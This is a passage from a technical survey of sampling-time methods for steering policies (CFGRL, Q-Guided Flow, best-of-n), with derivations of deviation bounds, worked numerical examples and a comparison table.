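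direction = (1 − w) · direction with a blank label + w · direction with the label "good"

The *guidance weight* w is the deviation setting. With w = 0 the policy imitates the data, with w = 1 it imitates the good actions, and larger values exaggerate the difference between the two. By Bayes' rule, the good actions follow a distribution proportional to π_ref(a | s) · P(good | s, a), so the mixed directions aim at

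π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · P(good | s, a)^w

Frans and colleagues prove that such a policy has at least as high a return as the reference if the probability of being good never falls as the advantage rises. They assume exact advantages and exact sampling. If the probability of being good were proportional to exp(advantage), the formula would give an exponentially tilted policy with w = 1/β.

Frans and colleagues point out that, with the yes-or-no label they actually use, the ideal policy is the same for every w above zero. An action is either good or not, so P(good | s, a) is 1 or 0, and neither number changes when raised to a positive power. In the three-answer example, the reference's expected reward is 0.35, so the answers worth 1 and 2 are good. The ideal policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0, 0.83 and 0.17. Its expected reward is 1.17 at 1.20 nats, well below the ideal curve,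 which already reaches 1.38 at 1.11 nats.

Changing w nevertheless changed the results in practice. A likely reason is that the network guides actions that are still partly noise and may turn out good or bad. The probability that such an action turns out good lies between 0 and 1, so raising it to a power changes it. Adjusting w therefore works, but the theory does not specify how much deviation a given w produces.

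CFGRL had the highest or joint highest average success rate on 13 of 17 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. Frans and colleagues tried several settings of every method on each task. CFGRL needed one training run for all its settings, while the other methods needed a new run for each. With only four runs per task, the averages are rough. On one maze task, for example, CFGRL succeeded 75% of the time with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, while two alternatives reached 98%.

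CFGRL can also work without value estimates when the task is to reach a goal. The goal replaces the label, and the network learns which actions in the data came before reaching it. Setting w = 1 gives ordinary imitation for a chosen goal. Setting w = 3 on every task gave a higher success rate than ordinary imitation on 17 of 24 tasks, the same rate on four and a lower rate on three. The rate rose from 4% to 30% in the largest point-maze task and from 13% to 37% in a block-moving task controlled from images.

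More guidance usually improved performance up to some value of w. Above that value, performance sometimes fell, probably because the policy had moved too far from the recorded actions. Frans and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control*, report a similar pattern for ordinary PPO controllers. On two simple tasks, stronger guidance kept improving performance. On harder ones, such as making a simulated humanoid walk, performance was best at a guidance weight of around 1.1 to 1.2 and dropped sharply at 1.3. However, a weight of zero in their method gives a policy that ignores the current state, which would be a poor reference to return to.

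### Using value gradients during sampling

Labels reduce each value estimate to yes or no. Q-Guided Flow, a method from *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng et al., 2026), uses the estimates themselves. It trains one network to imitate the data and another to estimate the long-run value Q(s, a), and combines them only during sampling. The target is again the exponentially tilted policy, with Q(s, a) in place of the reward.

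The slope of the value network shows which way to move an action to raise its estimated value. The difficulty is that this network has seen only finished actions, so its slope at a half-finished one may be meaningless. Zhou and colleagues therefore guess the finished action by taking the whole remaining path in one large step. If the half-finished action is a_t, a fraction t of the path is complete, and the imitation network gives direction v, then

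â = a_t + (1 − t) · v

new direction = v + (1/β) · slope of Q at â

Suppose a steering value is −0.4 a quarter of the way through sampling, and v is 0.8. The guess for the final value is −0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.2. If Q is −(a − 0.8)², its slope at 0.2 is 1.2, so with 1/β = 0.5 the new direction is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. With ten steps in total, the next step moves the value to −0.26 instead of −0.32. The user can change 1/β at any time without retraining either network.

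A mathematically stricter version would calculate how each change to the half-finished action affects the final one. Zhou and colleagues tried this and found it worse, because the resulting slopes were very sensitive to noise. They also tried taking the slope directly at the half-finished action, which produced the highest estimated values of any method but poor performance. Its actions were also the furthest from those in the data, which suggests that the method was exploiting errors in the value network.

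On 20 simulated manipulation tasks with ten runs each, Q-Guided Flow outperformed CFGRL and the other earlier methods that act only during sampling, and performed about as well as the best method that trains a policy to maximise value. All methods in this comparison used the same value network. Raising the guidance weight greatly improved performance on most tasks, but too large a weight reduced it by pushing actions outside the range of the data.

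The method depends more on the value network than on the reference. When Zhou and colleagues trained the value network on half or a quarter of the data, performance dropped on some tasks, but reducing the imitation network's data in the same way made little difference. An operator with a well-tested controller but poor value estimates therefore has less to gain from this kind of guidance.

### Choosing the best of several samples

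With best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n samples from the reference, the deviation setting is n itself, and n = 1 gives the reference. Unlike λ or w, n comes with a known limit on the deviation:

D(π, π_ref) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from giving each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference's answers that score lower. Under the reference, every rank is equally likely. An answer of rank u is the best of n only if the other n − 1 all rank below it, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the best, so selection multiplies the answer's probability by n · u^(n−1). The deviation is the average logarithm of this factor, log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u). For the best of n, the average of log u is −1/n, so the deviation is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is exact if no two answers have the same score, and ties make the deviation smaller.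 With n = 3 the formula gives 0.43 nats, while the actual deviation in the three-answer example is 0.28.

If rewards follow a normal distribution under the reference, the bound σ√(2K) on the gain is exact, so it is easy to calculate how close best-of-n comes to the Pareto front. The table gives gains in standard deviations of the reward.

| n | Deviation (nats) | Average gain with best-of-n | Largest possible gain at that deviation |
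|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |

Best-of-n reaches 91 to 93% of the possible gain in these three cases. This fits the measurements by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, in which best-of-n stayed on or near the estimated front.

Because only the order of the rewards matters, a developer who replaces the reward model can keep the same n and still know how far the policy can move on each prompt. However, the reward model's scores may still be wrong, and the true reward can fall as n grows.

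The main drawback is that large deviations require many samples. Once n is large, each doubling adds only about 0.69 nats, so reaching 10 nats would take roughly 60,000 samples per answer. In a control task, the bound also applies to each decision separately, so a controller that picks the best of 16 actions at each of 100 successive steps can deviate by up to 184 nats over the run.

Zhou and colleagues compared best-of-n with their method, Q-Guided Flow, on the manipulation tasks. Picking the best of 4 actions from the reference policy did worse than Q-Guided Flow despite needing far more computation, while picking the best of 16 did slightly better. Drawing 4 actions with Q-Guided Flow and keeping the best matched the best of 16 from the reference policy.

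### Comparing the methods

| Method | Models needed for sampling | Sampling cost | Exactness | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeRa | Reference and one trained model | About double in time and memory | Approximate for answers longer than one token | λ from 0; text can break down at 5 or 10 |
| Imitating mixed logits | One model per setting | Normal | Approximate, with added training error | One λ per training run |
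| Added layer | One model with an extra layer | Double memory for earlier tokens, slower output | Approximate, as with DeRa | Any λ; dialogue tests went up to 2 |
| Mixed weights | One merged model per setting | Normal | No guarantee | Mainly λ from 0 to 1 |
| CFGRL | One network with a label or goal | Two directions per step | Approximate; with yes-or-no labels the ideal policy ignores w | w from 0; the useful limit varies by task |
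| Q-Guided Flow | Reference and value network | One value gradient per step | Approximate | 1/β from 0; too much leaves the data |
| Best-of-n | Reference and a scoring model | n samples and n scores | Exact selection with a known KL bound, slightly below the front | Whole numbers; deviation grows only as log n |

Of these settings, only n fixes or limits the deviation by itself, and the same λ can mean a small change for one pair of models and a large one for another. A developer should therefore measure the deviation at several values before offering a setting to users. With DeRa this takes little extra computation, since both models' next-token probabilities are already available at each step. For a guided controller, the developer can start the guided and unguided versions from the same noise and compare the two actions. The developer can then label each value of the setting with its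 measured deviation. Frans and colleagues plot success against guidance weight, as do Zhou and colleagues, so neither set of curves shows how much deviation each gain required.
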